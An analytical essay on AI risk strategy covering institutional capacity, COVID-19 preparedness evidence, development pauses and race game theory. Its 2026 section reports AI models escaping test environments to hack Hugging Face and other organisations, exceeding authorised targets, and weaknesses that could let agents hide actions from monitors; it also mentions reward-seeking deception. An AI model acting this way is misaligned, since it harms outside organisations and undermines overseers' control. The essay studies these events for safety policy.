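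Greenblatt thinks that most effort should go towards Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies, rather than towards the international cooperation in Plan A. This makes sense if Plan A is unlikely whatever people do. On his figures, a campaign that shifted one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the overall risk by about 0.7 points. A campaign inside a company could easily lower it more if it had a good chance of turning a very bad situation into a mediocre one. Companies are institutions, so his advice still fits the claim that institutions' capacity decides the outcome, but it applies to a much smaller group of people than the claim usually brings to mind.

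### The largest cause and the one people can change

The following numbers are invented. Alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each cell gives the probability of a catastrophe.

| | Weak institutions | Strong institutions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 10% | 3% | 6.5% |
| Alignment is hard | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Average | 45% | 16.5% | |

Strong institutions lower the average risk by 28.5 points, from 45 per cent to 16.5 per cent. Counting weak and strong institutions equally, the average risk is 48.5 points lower if alignment is easy than if it is hard (6.5 per cent instead of 55 per cent). Difficulty is therefore much the larger cause, but people can't change how hard the problem is. Better methods would lower the numbers in the bottom row, but in Carlsmith's terms they are a better response to the same problem. Since the largest cause of the outcome need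 not be the one people can change, someone who accepts that difficulty matters most could still sensibly spend a career on institutions.

The ranking also depends heavily on how well the best achievable institutions would cope with a very hard alignment problem, which nobody knows because there has never been a comparable case. If strong institutions could cut the risk in the hard case to 10 per cent instead of 30, they would lower the average from 45 per cent to 6.5. The difference between hard and easy alignment would also be 38.5 points, so the two causes would rank equally.

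In the original table, strong institutions reduce the risk by 7 points if alignment is easy and by 50 points if it is hard. Someone who is 90 per cent confident that alignment is easy should therefore expect them to reduce the risk by about 11 points, while someone equally confident that it is hard should expect about 46. These two people could disagree sharply about the importance of governance while agreeing on every number in the table. I suspect that some of the real disagreement about governance arises this way.

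Comparing causes only by their full effect would also be a mistake, since nobody can switch from weak institutions to strong ones. If ten years of work raised the chance of strong institutions from 20 per cent to 30, the average risk would fall by 2.85 points. If the same effort went into technical research and reduced the risk in the worst cell from 80 per cent to 70, the average risk would fall by 4 points. Carlsmith similarly recommends looking for the improvements in competence with the highest expected value, rather than aiming for safety in every possible case, though he is disturbed by how many approaches amount to a plan to die if the problem is hard.

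### Would either one be enough?

In the altered table, where strong institutions cut the risk in the hard case to 10 per cent, catastrophe is likely only if alignment is hard and institutions are weak. Some people in online debates about AI safety think the real world roughly fits this pattern. They argue that competent global governance could prevent anyone from building superintelligence for as long as necessary, and that a civilization that could coordinate on that scale could probably solve many of its other problems too. Alternatively, they argue, if researchers had a complete solution to alignment, they would control the first very powerful systems, and most of them could be trusted to choose something good for everybody.

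The argument about governance works in Carlsmith's model because a developer that never goes beyond its safety range doesn't need a wider one. But the restraint would have to last indefinitely and cover every developer, including those that enter the field after computing power has become much cheaper. It would also mean giving up the benefits of superintelligence, which Carlsmith considers acceptable if the alternative is failure.

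I find the argument about a technical solution less convincing. It assumes that the people who understand the systems will decide how to use them, but the physicists who designed the hydrogen bomb had very little say over it. Company executives, investors and governments would all want to influence what the AI does. A researcher who did gain sole control would have to turn down almost unlimited power. Nielsen's worry about rivals who build without safeguards would also remain.

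Both arguments also assume complete success, but partial success is more likely. A treaty might delay superintelligence by five years and then collapse. That delay may save everyone if alignment research needs another four years, but it probably won't if the research needs twenty. Neither the treaty nor the research would have been enough alone. Even people who think one complete solution would be enough generally favour working on both.

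### Karnofsky's argument from luck

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, offers a different challenge to the capacity claim in *Success without dignity* (2023). He argues that humanity has a more than 10 per cent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the research communities focused on that risk hardly grow and have no surprising insights. He thinks that, because a takeover is a fairly specific event, anyone who considers it certain under such broad conditions bears the burden of proof.

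Developers would first have to make AI that is safe and about as capable as people. Karnofsky thinks this could be trivial or extremely hard. A model trained on a huge amount of human writing may already have a good concept of what its supervisor wants, so a little more training might be enough to make it act accordingly. Companies might also catch many of the remaining problems for commercial reasons. For example, they could search hard for inputs that make their models misbehave in order to avoid lawsuits.

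The world would then have to deal with more advanced AI and with careless or malicious developers. By that time, aligned systems might greatly outnumber misaligned ones. They might find an alignment method that needs few resources and works at any level of capability, or fix security holes well enough to contain even very capable AI. They might also demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict standards and monitor everyone's compliance.

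One of the favourable circumstances in this story has since disappeared. When Karnofsky wrote, the most capable models had received very little reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. They therefore had little opportunity to earn rewards by deceiving their supervisors. Reinforcement learning is now a large part of training, and developers often reward the result of a long task without supervising every step. Karnofsky had guessed that training would move in this direction and listed it as a danger.

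Karnofsky considers three objections. AI might become far more capable than its supervisors before they have any aligned systems to help them. It might be very hard to build human-level AI without giving it ambitious goals of its own. Or a few misaligned systems might be able to cause a catastrophe even though aligned ones outnumber them. He gives each objection a probability below 50 per cent, but any one of them could be enough to make his story wrong. If each had a probability of 40 per cent and they were independent, the chance that none of them was true would be only about 22 per cent. That is still consistent with his conclusion, since he claims only a little more than 10 per cent.

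If Karnofsky is right, humanity could survive without growth in the specialised field. Institutions could still matter a great deal. If the chance of survival were only slightly above 10 per cent, the chance of takeover would be almost 90 per cent, and better institutions might remove most of that risk. Luck and institutions can also work together. In Karnofsky's story about a demonstration of danger, AI provides the evidence by luck, but governments still have to understand it and act on it.

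Karnofsky wants people to keep trying because he thinks every improvement helps. He observes that most successful human projects, including the eradication of smallpox, look terrible up close. A reader of *Success without dignity* was less hopeful about muddling through. The reader pointed out that social media companies made comparatively little effort to prevent harm to society, and that people don't seem to be getting better at repairing the problems new technology creates. These examples show that societies often adapt badly, but smallpox and social media, like Casper's warheads, can't plan.

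### Did preparedness help against COVID-19?

The probabilities above are all guesses or inventions. COVID-19 provides data on a related question, because researchers had scored countries' ability to deal with an epidemic before it began. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, rated countries on matters such as disease detection, emergency response and the strength of their health systems. The World Health Organization had also been assessing countries through its Joint External Evaluations.

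Early results did not support the scores. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared both measures with reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to July 2020. The correlations were weak, at 0.31 and 0.37, and countries that scored as better prepared reported slightly more deaths.

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, carried out a much larger study of 177 countries and territories, using data up to the end of September 2021. They used estimates of total infections and deaths, corrected for under-reporting, to analyse infections per person and the share of infected people who died. They adjusted both outcomes for factors such as altitude, income and the age of the population, then tested whether the remaining differences between countries were associated with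 measures of preparedness, health care, government and trust.

Neither the preparedness scores nor broader measures of government effectiveness and state fragility had a meaningful association with either outcome. The result for the broader measures is stronger evidence against the capacity claim, because they cover much more than plans for epidemics. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all scored poorly but had low adjusted rates of infection and death. A country's age structure alone explained about 47 per cent of the variation in the death rate among infected people. However, the researchers tested 28 measures and set a strict threshold for significance to avoid false positives, so they could have missed modest effects.

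Trust had a clearer association with infections. If the relationship were causal and every country had at least as much trust between people as Denmark, there would have been about 40 per cent fewer infections worldwide, compared with about 13 per cent fewer for the equivalent calculation on trust in government. Trust had no association with the death rate among people who were already infected. This pattern is plausible, since people who trust each other may be more willing to keep their distance or accept a vaccine, but trust has little effect on whether a patient in intensive care survives. However, the study was not designed to identify causes, and the background factors left about 61 per cent of the variation in infections unexplained.

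Later studies found more evidence that preparedness helped. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared preparedness scores with death rates in major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that better-prepared countries tended to have lower death rates.

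In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimated that high-income countries had recorded about 75 per cent of their COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, while countries in sub-Saharan Africa had recorded about 9 per cent. Well-prepared countries test more people and so find more cases, which makes them look worse in official statistics. After correcting for this and for income, they found that a 10 per cent higher preparedness score was associated with 13.5 per cent fewer infections in the first 100 days and 9 per cent fewer in the first 300. Age-adjusted deaths were about 16 per cent lower in the first 100 days and 10 per cent lower in the first 300, although the uncertainty range for the last figure just reaches zero.

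Under-reporting can explain why the earliest studies went wrong, but not the whole disagreement between Ledesma's group and Bollyky's, since both used modelled estimates from the same institute that already corrected for missing cases. The two groups covered different periods and adjusted for different factors, so the estimated benefit of preparedness seems to depend on such choices. The institute's estimates are also least reliable for countries with poor records, where a statistical model fills in much of the missing information.

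*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of this uncertainty by counting deaths from all causes in 59 countries with complete monthly records. It compared each year's deaths with the number predicted from the 2015 to 2019 trend. Countries with higher preparedness scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when the researchers analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the relationship weakened and was no longer significant in most years. The scores seemed mainly to distinguish rich countries from poorer ones.

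The implications for institutions are unclear. Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect. Good institutions may also help make a country rich. If they do, comparing only countries of similar wealth removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Jang and colleagues themselves treat economic development as a stand-in for stable institutions and effective government. Their results are much stronger evidence against the usefulness of the score than against the value of institutional capacity, broadly defined.

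I think the evidence supports a modest benefit from preparedness, though its size is very uncertain. The evidence clearly doesn't support the idea that a country's measured capacity largely decided how well it did.

### From pandemics to AI

The same counting problem almost certainly affects AI. A company that tests its models thoroughly and publishes what it finds will report more instances of dangerous behaviour than one that does little testing. Ranking companies by reported incidents would therefore repeat the mistake of the early COVID-19 studies.

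The difference between having a plan and using it probably matters for AI too. Bollyky and colleagues suggest that the preparedness scores failed to account for poor leadership and dysfunctional politics. A score for AI readiness could easily have the same flaw if it counted published safety policies and regulators' staff, but not whether a minister would halt a profitable project because of an uncertain warning. This lends some support to Greenblatt's emphasis on political will.

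The finding about trust is harder to apply to AI. Controlling a virus requires millions of people to change their daily behaviour, so their trust in one another matters directly. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems. Trust between those companies, or between rival governments, might be very important, but the COVID-19 studies didn't measure it.

Countries also had time to recover from a bad start. If Goldschmidt's figures reflect a real effect of preparedness, capable countries did badly at first but used the following year well. Like Watney's comparison to fire safety, this experience is a better guide to AI accidents and misuse than to a superintelligence that escapes control.

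The pandemic produced 177 national outcomes, which varied widely. If one developer loses control of a superintelligence, there may be a single outcome for everyone. Suppose that nine developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe and the tenth has a 30 per cent chance, all independently. The total risk is about 36 per cent. Halving the risk from each of the nine would reduce the total only to about 33 per cent, whereas halving the risk from the tenth would reduce it to about 22 per cent. The average quality of institutions could therefore be high and still be a poor guide to the danger if the least careful developer was outside their reach.

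## Delaying the development of dangerous AI

If one careless developer can account for much of the danger, an obvious response is to hold all developers back until somebody knows how to proceed safely. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* counts several measures as slowing down. They include cutting AI funding in general, moving people and money away from the riskiest work, and halting a whole category of work until there is strong confidence in its safety. A halt is the most demanding of these, and it depends on a series of steps:

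1. Someone recognises the danger.
2. Someone with the authority to do so orders a stop.
3. The stop holds, so the work doesn't simply continue elsewhere.
4. Researchers use the time to make AI safer.
5. A test shows when it is safe to resume.

If each of the five steps had an independent 80 per cent chance of success (an invented figure), all of them would succeed about a third of the time.

Danger is hard to recognise when capabilities grow gradually. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, points out in *What would actually reduce AI risk* that people soon treat as normal what would have worried them a couple of years earlier. He therefore wants developers and governments to agree on red lines in advance and plan what they will do if a model crosses one. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that pausing too early is also risky, because people may decide the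 pause was pointless and then refuse a later one that would have been useful.

A chief executive can halt one company's training runs and a government can halt those on its own territory, but nobody has the authority to halt them worldwide. A government might also exempt national security work, which Bostrom expects would push AI development into the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent alignment research. Other work might continue in secret, or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states.

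Researchers then have to use the pause to make AI safer. Carlsmith argues that human alignment researchers are too few and too slow to do this alone, so he wants AI systems to do much of the research. Some people would therefore have to be allowed to run fairly powerful models during the pause, so it could not be a complete shutdown. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would rather use the time to make people more intelligent and have those people solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade. Biologists would first have to develop the methods, and the enhanced researchers would still be scarce and limited to the speed of human brains.

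Finally, somebody has to decide when to resume development. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's chance of failing each safety test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 20 per cent risk passes 80 per cent of the time and one with a 10 per cent risk passes 90 per cent. A few such tests can expose a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish these two. Some advocates of a pause want a much stricter standard, such as a formal proof of safety. Carlsmith thinks this could be a mistake, because other dangers to civilization continue during the wait. Bostrom also worries that decision-makers may procrastinate, postponing the restart each time the date arrives.

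### Restraint by one developer or by many

Carlsmith distinguishes restraint that one developer can exercise alone from restraint that several exercise together. A developer that is six months ahead, for example, can "burn a lead" by spending six months on safety and still be level with its rivals at the end. This needs no regulator, and the pause ends when a rival catches up. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it is unlikely to turn into a permanent ban or to require a powerful enforcement agency. But he thinks it is unclear who is ahead at present, and that any lead is a few months. If several developers race to build a lead to burn later, they shorten the time available to everyone.

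A developer can instead drop out of the race. It might do so because it refuses to endanger humanity even if others will, or because it hopes to ease the pressure on its rivals. It could then put more resources into safety research and publish the results. However, the developers still in the race would remain as dangerous as before, except to the extent that they used this research.

Collective restraint can last longer than individual restraint and can cover careless developers, but somebody has to enforce it. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about regulation within one country. Before taking a dangerous step, a company would have to submit a safety case, a detailed argument that the step is safe, and a neutral third party would have to approve it. Regulators already ask for something similar from airlines and nuclear power stations. The regulator would not gain control of the AI systems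 themselves, just as an aviation authority can certify aircraft without building them, and companies could go on competing.

This arrangement would be much harder to set up between rival states. International inspectors might need to see the methods behind a new American system to judge whether it was safe, and the United States would expect some inspectors to pass those methods to China. Any leak would also help secret projects catch up, which would shorten the pause. Carlsmith considers this a serious obstacle to any agreement under which rivals both restrain AI and approve its further development.

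### Chips and better algorithms

Enforcers need something they can find and count, and advanced AI chips suit this well. Their production depends on very few companies. Carlsmith's examples are TSMC, which manufactures the chips, and ASML, which builds the machines that chip factories need. AI companies install the chips in large data centres that use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. A government or a coalition could restrict sales, inspect the sites or require chips that report their location.

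Better algorithms weaken this leverage because they let a developer reach the same performance with fewer chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If the leading developer paused while a rogue project with a tenth of its computing power carried on, the project would need a tenfold gain in efficiency to catch up. That would take about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months, with a range of about 17 months to almost four years across the confidence interval. A project with 1 per cent of the leader's computing power would need about four and a half years at the central rate.

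Algorithms could improve more slowly during a pause, since researchers need many chips to test new ones, or faster if AI systems did the research. A coalition might tighten its limits on computing power as algorithms improve. But if it halved the limit every 8 months, the limit after four years would be one sixty-fourth of the original, and inspectors would have to monitor far smaller and more common computers.

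Governments could also restrict research on algorithms directly. Carlsmith thinks a determined government could deter most of this research at home, as governments already do with research on chemical weapons. But governments would need surveillance that he finds much more frightening than chip inspections to be highly confident that no secret project existed anywhere. He concludes that a large coalition could probably prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but doubts that a pause could last for decades.

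### What delay costs

The main drawback of delay is that people have to wait for the benefits of safe AI. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gave an extreme version of this argument. He estimated that every second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses about 10²⁹ potential human lives if future people can live as computer simulations, and more than 10 trillion if they need biological bodies. He still concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, at least for someone who wants to maximise total well-being. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would use up less than 1 per cent of that time.

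His later paper on timing reaches a very different conclusion because it counts only people alive today. Most of them will die within a few decades anyway, and aligned superintelligence might cure ageing, so Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He assumes people have an average of 40 more years to live without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, the life expectancy of someone who always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would increase life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 97 per cent.

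Developers can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is when the risk of extinction has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the annual death rate before superintelligence (2.5 per cent), m₁ is the rate afterwards (about 0.07 per cent) and r is the rate at which the risk declines. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, his formula gives these results:

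| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Delaying AI development achieves too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime if safety research is very slow, while a short delay is enough if the research is very fast.

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Haggstrom calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom says that his models do not, on their own, support any particular policy. Carlsmith's main objection is that the models leave out future generations. He assumes a 0.1 per cent annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, and a death rate of 0.75 per cent a year, which is lower than Bostrom's and roughly the share of the world's population that currently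 dies each year. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on whose interests count. He thinks research could easily achieve this each year for several years, though maybe not for decades.

Delay can also shift power. Democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states that regulate less. Carlsmith is most concerned that countries would enforce a pause by merging all AI development into one project, or by letting one state become strong enough to coerce the rest. Either could leave a very small group in control of the technology.

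A long pause might also end in a sudden jump in capability. If large training runs stopped for four years while algorithms kept improving at Ho's central rate, the first new run would achieve as much as an old run with 64 times the computing power. Bostrom fears that such rapid progress would be riskier than steady progress, partly because society would have had no chance to adapt to the systems in between. Carlsmith's answer is to require developers to meet a safety standard at each new level of capability before moving on to the next, instead of relying on a single pause.

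### One extra year at the right moment

Todd's proposal avoids much of this downside. He is not sure an indefinite pause is feasible or even desirable, but he favours one extra year, especially if it comes when AI becomes able to improve itself in a continuing loop. He thinks the year could significantly reduce the risks while postponing the benefits only a little, and that it would be much easier to achieve politically than an indefinite pause. Ideally, he would spread the surge in capabilities from this self-improvement over ten years, instead of the 3 to 12 months it might take by default.

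Bostrom's work suggests why a year's delay could be more useful late in AI development than early on. Until very capable AI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which safety methods will still work on stronger ones. Once they have the real system, they can examine it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own research. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and diminishing returns after that. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing before full deployment.

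This plan requires developers to contain a dangerous system while they study it. It also requires someone to recognise the right moment, which outsiders may be unable to do if AI first begins to improve itself inside a company. Governments could also use up most of the year negotiating. Todd therefore wants researchers to work out now how countries could check that others were observing a pause, and to start building contacts between Chinese and Western scientists.

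### Two precedents in biology

Biologists have held back dangerous work before. In July 1974, 11 scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. The pause lasted about seven months, until some 140 participants met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories took precautions in proportion to the risk. Riskier experiments would require sealed facilities and bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous would remain off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules for the research it funded.

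All five steps worked reasonably well. The researchers themselves recognised the danger, and a small scientific community that depended on public money had good reasons to comply. The request covered only a few kinds of experiment, and a conference was already planned to decide what to do next. Companies had little at stake at the time. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists should act before corporate researchers dominate a field, because afterwards it is too late.

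The halt to mirror-life research came even earlier in the technology's development. Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal. The group asked other researchers not to pursue it and funders not to pay for it unless strong evidence showed it was safe. They supported continued work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

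This halt has no end date. It has been fairly easy to keep because mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away when the scientists raised the alarm, and nobody was making money from them. AI companies, by contrast, would have to stop work that already earns them billions of dollars. The two cases show that researchers can hold back when the danger is clear and the sacrifice is small, but this is little evidence about what happens when the sacrifice is large.

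### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic remained open to burning a lead but was no longer committed to dropping out of the race.

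In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI (2026) explained that the test gave the models no direct internet access. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release, and the company deactivated it after the incident.

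OpenAI was slow to recognise what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

OpenAI decided for itself what to stop. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an immediate halt to research runs in which the company's most capable models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. OpenAI restored a limited and more secure way to execute code fairly quickly. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold when it published this account on 18 August. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued. OpenAI had another reason for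 caution, since it had determined on 7 August that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities.

OpenAI used the time mainly to isolate its research systems and monitor them more closely. The company now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities.

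OpenAI built a new test to check whether a model would exceed its instructions when a task was difficult or impossible. Its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without the usual safeguards, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it and interpreted the result. It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

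Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them as early as April. The company stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. This was again the company's own decision, and it did not halt all training.

In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that both resumed on 1 October. Before then, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and it repaired the previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. It said the agents had not found an easy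 way out that also hid their activity from its monitors.

Outsiders could not confirm that the repairs were sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier that year. One could have allowed agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by 22 October, when training had been running for three weeks.

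OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished product it had planned to release in October. In late September, Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that internal tests had found problems with the model's safety, its alignment and the way it handled the limits of its tasks. This is the best example from 2026 of a safety test leading a company to hold back a product, although it is unclear from the reports how far the model fell short. The decision did not affect GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had.

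The pauses delayed OpenAI's products only briefly. In November it released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, to paying users. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 per cent on one test of professional work at a twentieth of the cost. OpenAI had apparently stayed at the front despite the pauses, which may help to explain why it was willing to make them. The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about 7 per cent of the year that Todd proposes.

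GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. The rating suggests that the point when Todd would want the extra year is getting closer, though it does not show that AI can already improve itself in a continuing loop. OpenAI responded by widening its monitoring and tightening its filters, and released the model.

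## Reaching and keeping agreements among rivals

A pause much longer than OpenAI's would require its rivals to slow down too, and each developer has reason to fear that the others won't. Game theorists model such situations with two simple games, which lead to very different conclusions about whether rivals can restrain themselves.

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year in prison, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten. Confessing shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the other does, so two self-interested suspects will both confess and serve five years instead of one. Only something outside the game, such as a gang that punishes informers, would keep them silent.

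In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Half a stag is worth more than a hare, so each hunter should stay if he expects the other to stay, and otherwise go after a hare. Both staying and both leaving are stable outcomes, meaning that neither hunter would gain by changing plans alone. To catch the stag, the hunters need enough confidence in each other, but they don't need anyone to punish desertion.

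### Carlsmith's example

Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to treat AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. He imagines that your country and a rival could each rush to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it first and 60 per cent if the rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10 per cent.

He doesn't put numbers on how much each country would value the futures in which people survive, so the values here are assumptions: 1 for a world order it leads, 0.5 for one its rival leads, 0.75 for a shared order and 0 for extinction. Each country also believes it is the safer builder, so the table is the same for both, and each has an even chance of finishing first if both rush.

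| | Rival slows down | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You slow down | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.35 |

If the rival slows down, you do better by slowing down as well (0.675 against 0.5). If the rival rushes, you do better by rushing (0.35 against 0.2). This is a stag hunt, and on these numbers slowing down is better if you think the rival is at least 46 per cent likely to do the same.

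Carlsmith warns that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling, because a country that announces its rival will never cooperate gives that rival a reason to rush. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which is one reason they think racing is not in a country's own interest.

Overconfidence also makes agreement harder. Each country thinks it is the safer builder, and they can't both be right. If each accepted that the risk was 55 per cent whoever finished first, the confidence it needed in its rival would drop from 46 per cent to 33 per cent.

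The game also changes with how much a slowdown reduces the risk. Suppose slowing down together left a 40 per cent risk of extinction. Joint restraint would then be worth 0.45, less than the 0.5 from rushing alone but more than the 0.35 from a race. Each country would rush whatever it expected the other to do, and both would end up worse off than if they had slowed down. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever the remaining risk lies between one third and about 53 per cent. Above 53 per cent, both countries prefer a race to joint restraint. How much safety research achieves during a pause therefore affects whether countries will agree to one.

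Restraint could also be the only stable outcome. Carlsmith mentions that two rushed projects might fail separately and so add to the total risk. With the values above, if a race raised the risk to more than about 73 per cent, holding back would be better even while the rival rushed.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that the shared danger cancels out when each side compares its options, leaving only the fear of coming second. This would be correct if a country faced the same danger whatever it did, but in Carlsmith's example, rushing while the rival holds back raises the risk from 10 per cent to 50.

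All of this depends on what governments believe. A government that put the risk at 5 per cent, regardless of who built the system or how fast, would value rushing alone at 0.95, more than even a perfectly safe shared order, and would rush in every case. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that well-meaning developers will probably disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may decide the outcome for all. If five developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a system safe, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one did so.

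### Racing to the precipice

Countries and companies can also choose how much safety to sacrifice. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this choice with a few variables:

- *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. If *μ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
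- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the outcome is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If all the teams choose the same safety level *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.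 For two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) with *μ* = 1, safety is one half and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for several combinations:

| Teams, enmity and *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
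| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More enmity between teams always increases the danger. Adding teams usually does too, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, weak teams take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 6, the risk is about 2 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five.

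Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about their own strength or their rivals', because a team that discovers a close rival has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. However, the table also shows that once teams know their own strength, learning their rivals' strength can make the race safer or more dangerous.

### Does more information help?

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds chance, so a state's probability of winning depends on the size of its lead and on how decisive small leads are. A state with a lead of half a point wins 62 per cent of the time if decisiveness is set to 1, and 99 per cent of the time if it is set to 10.

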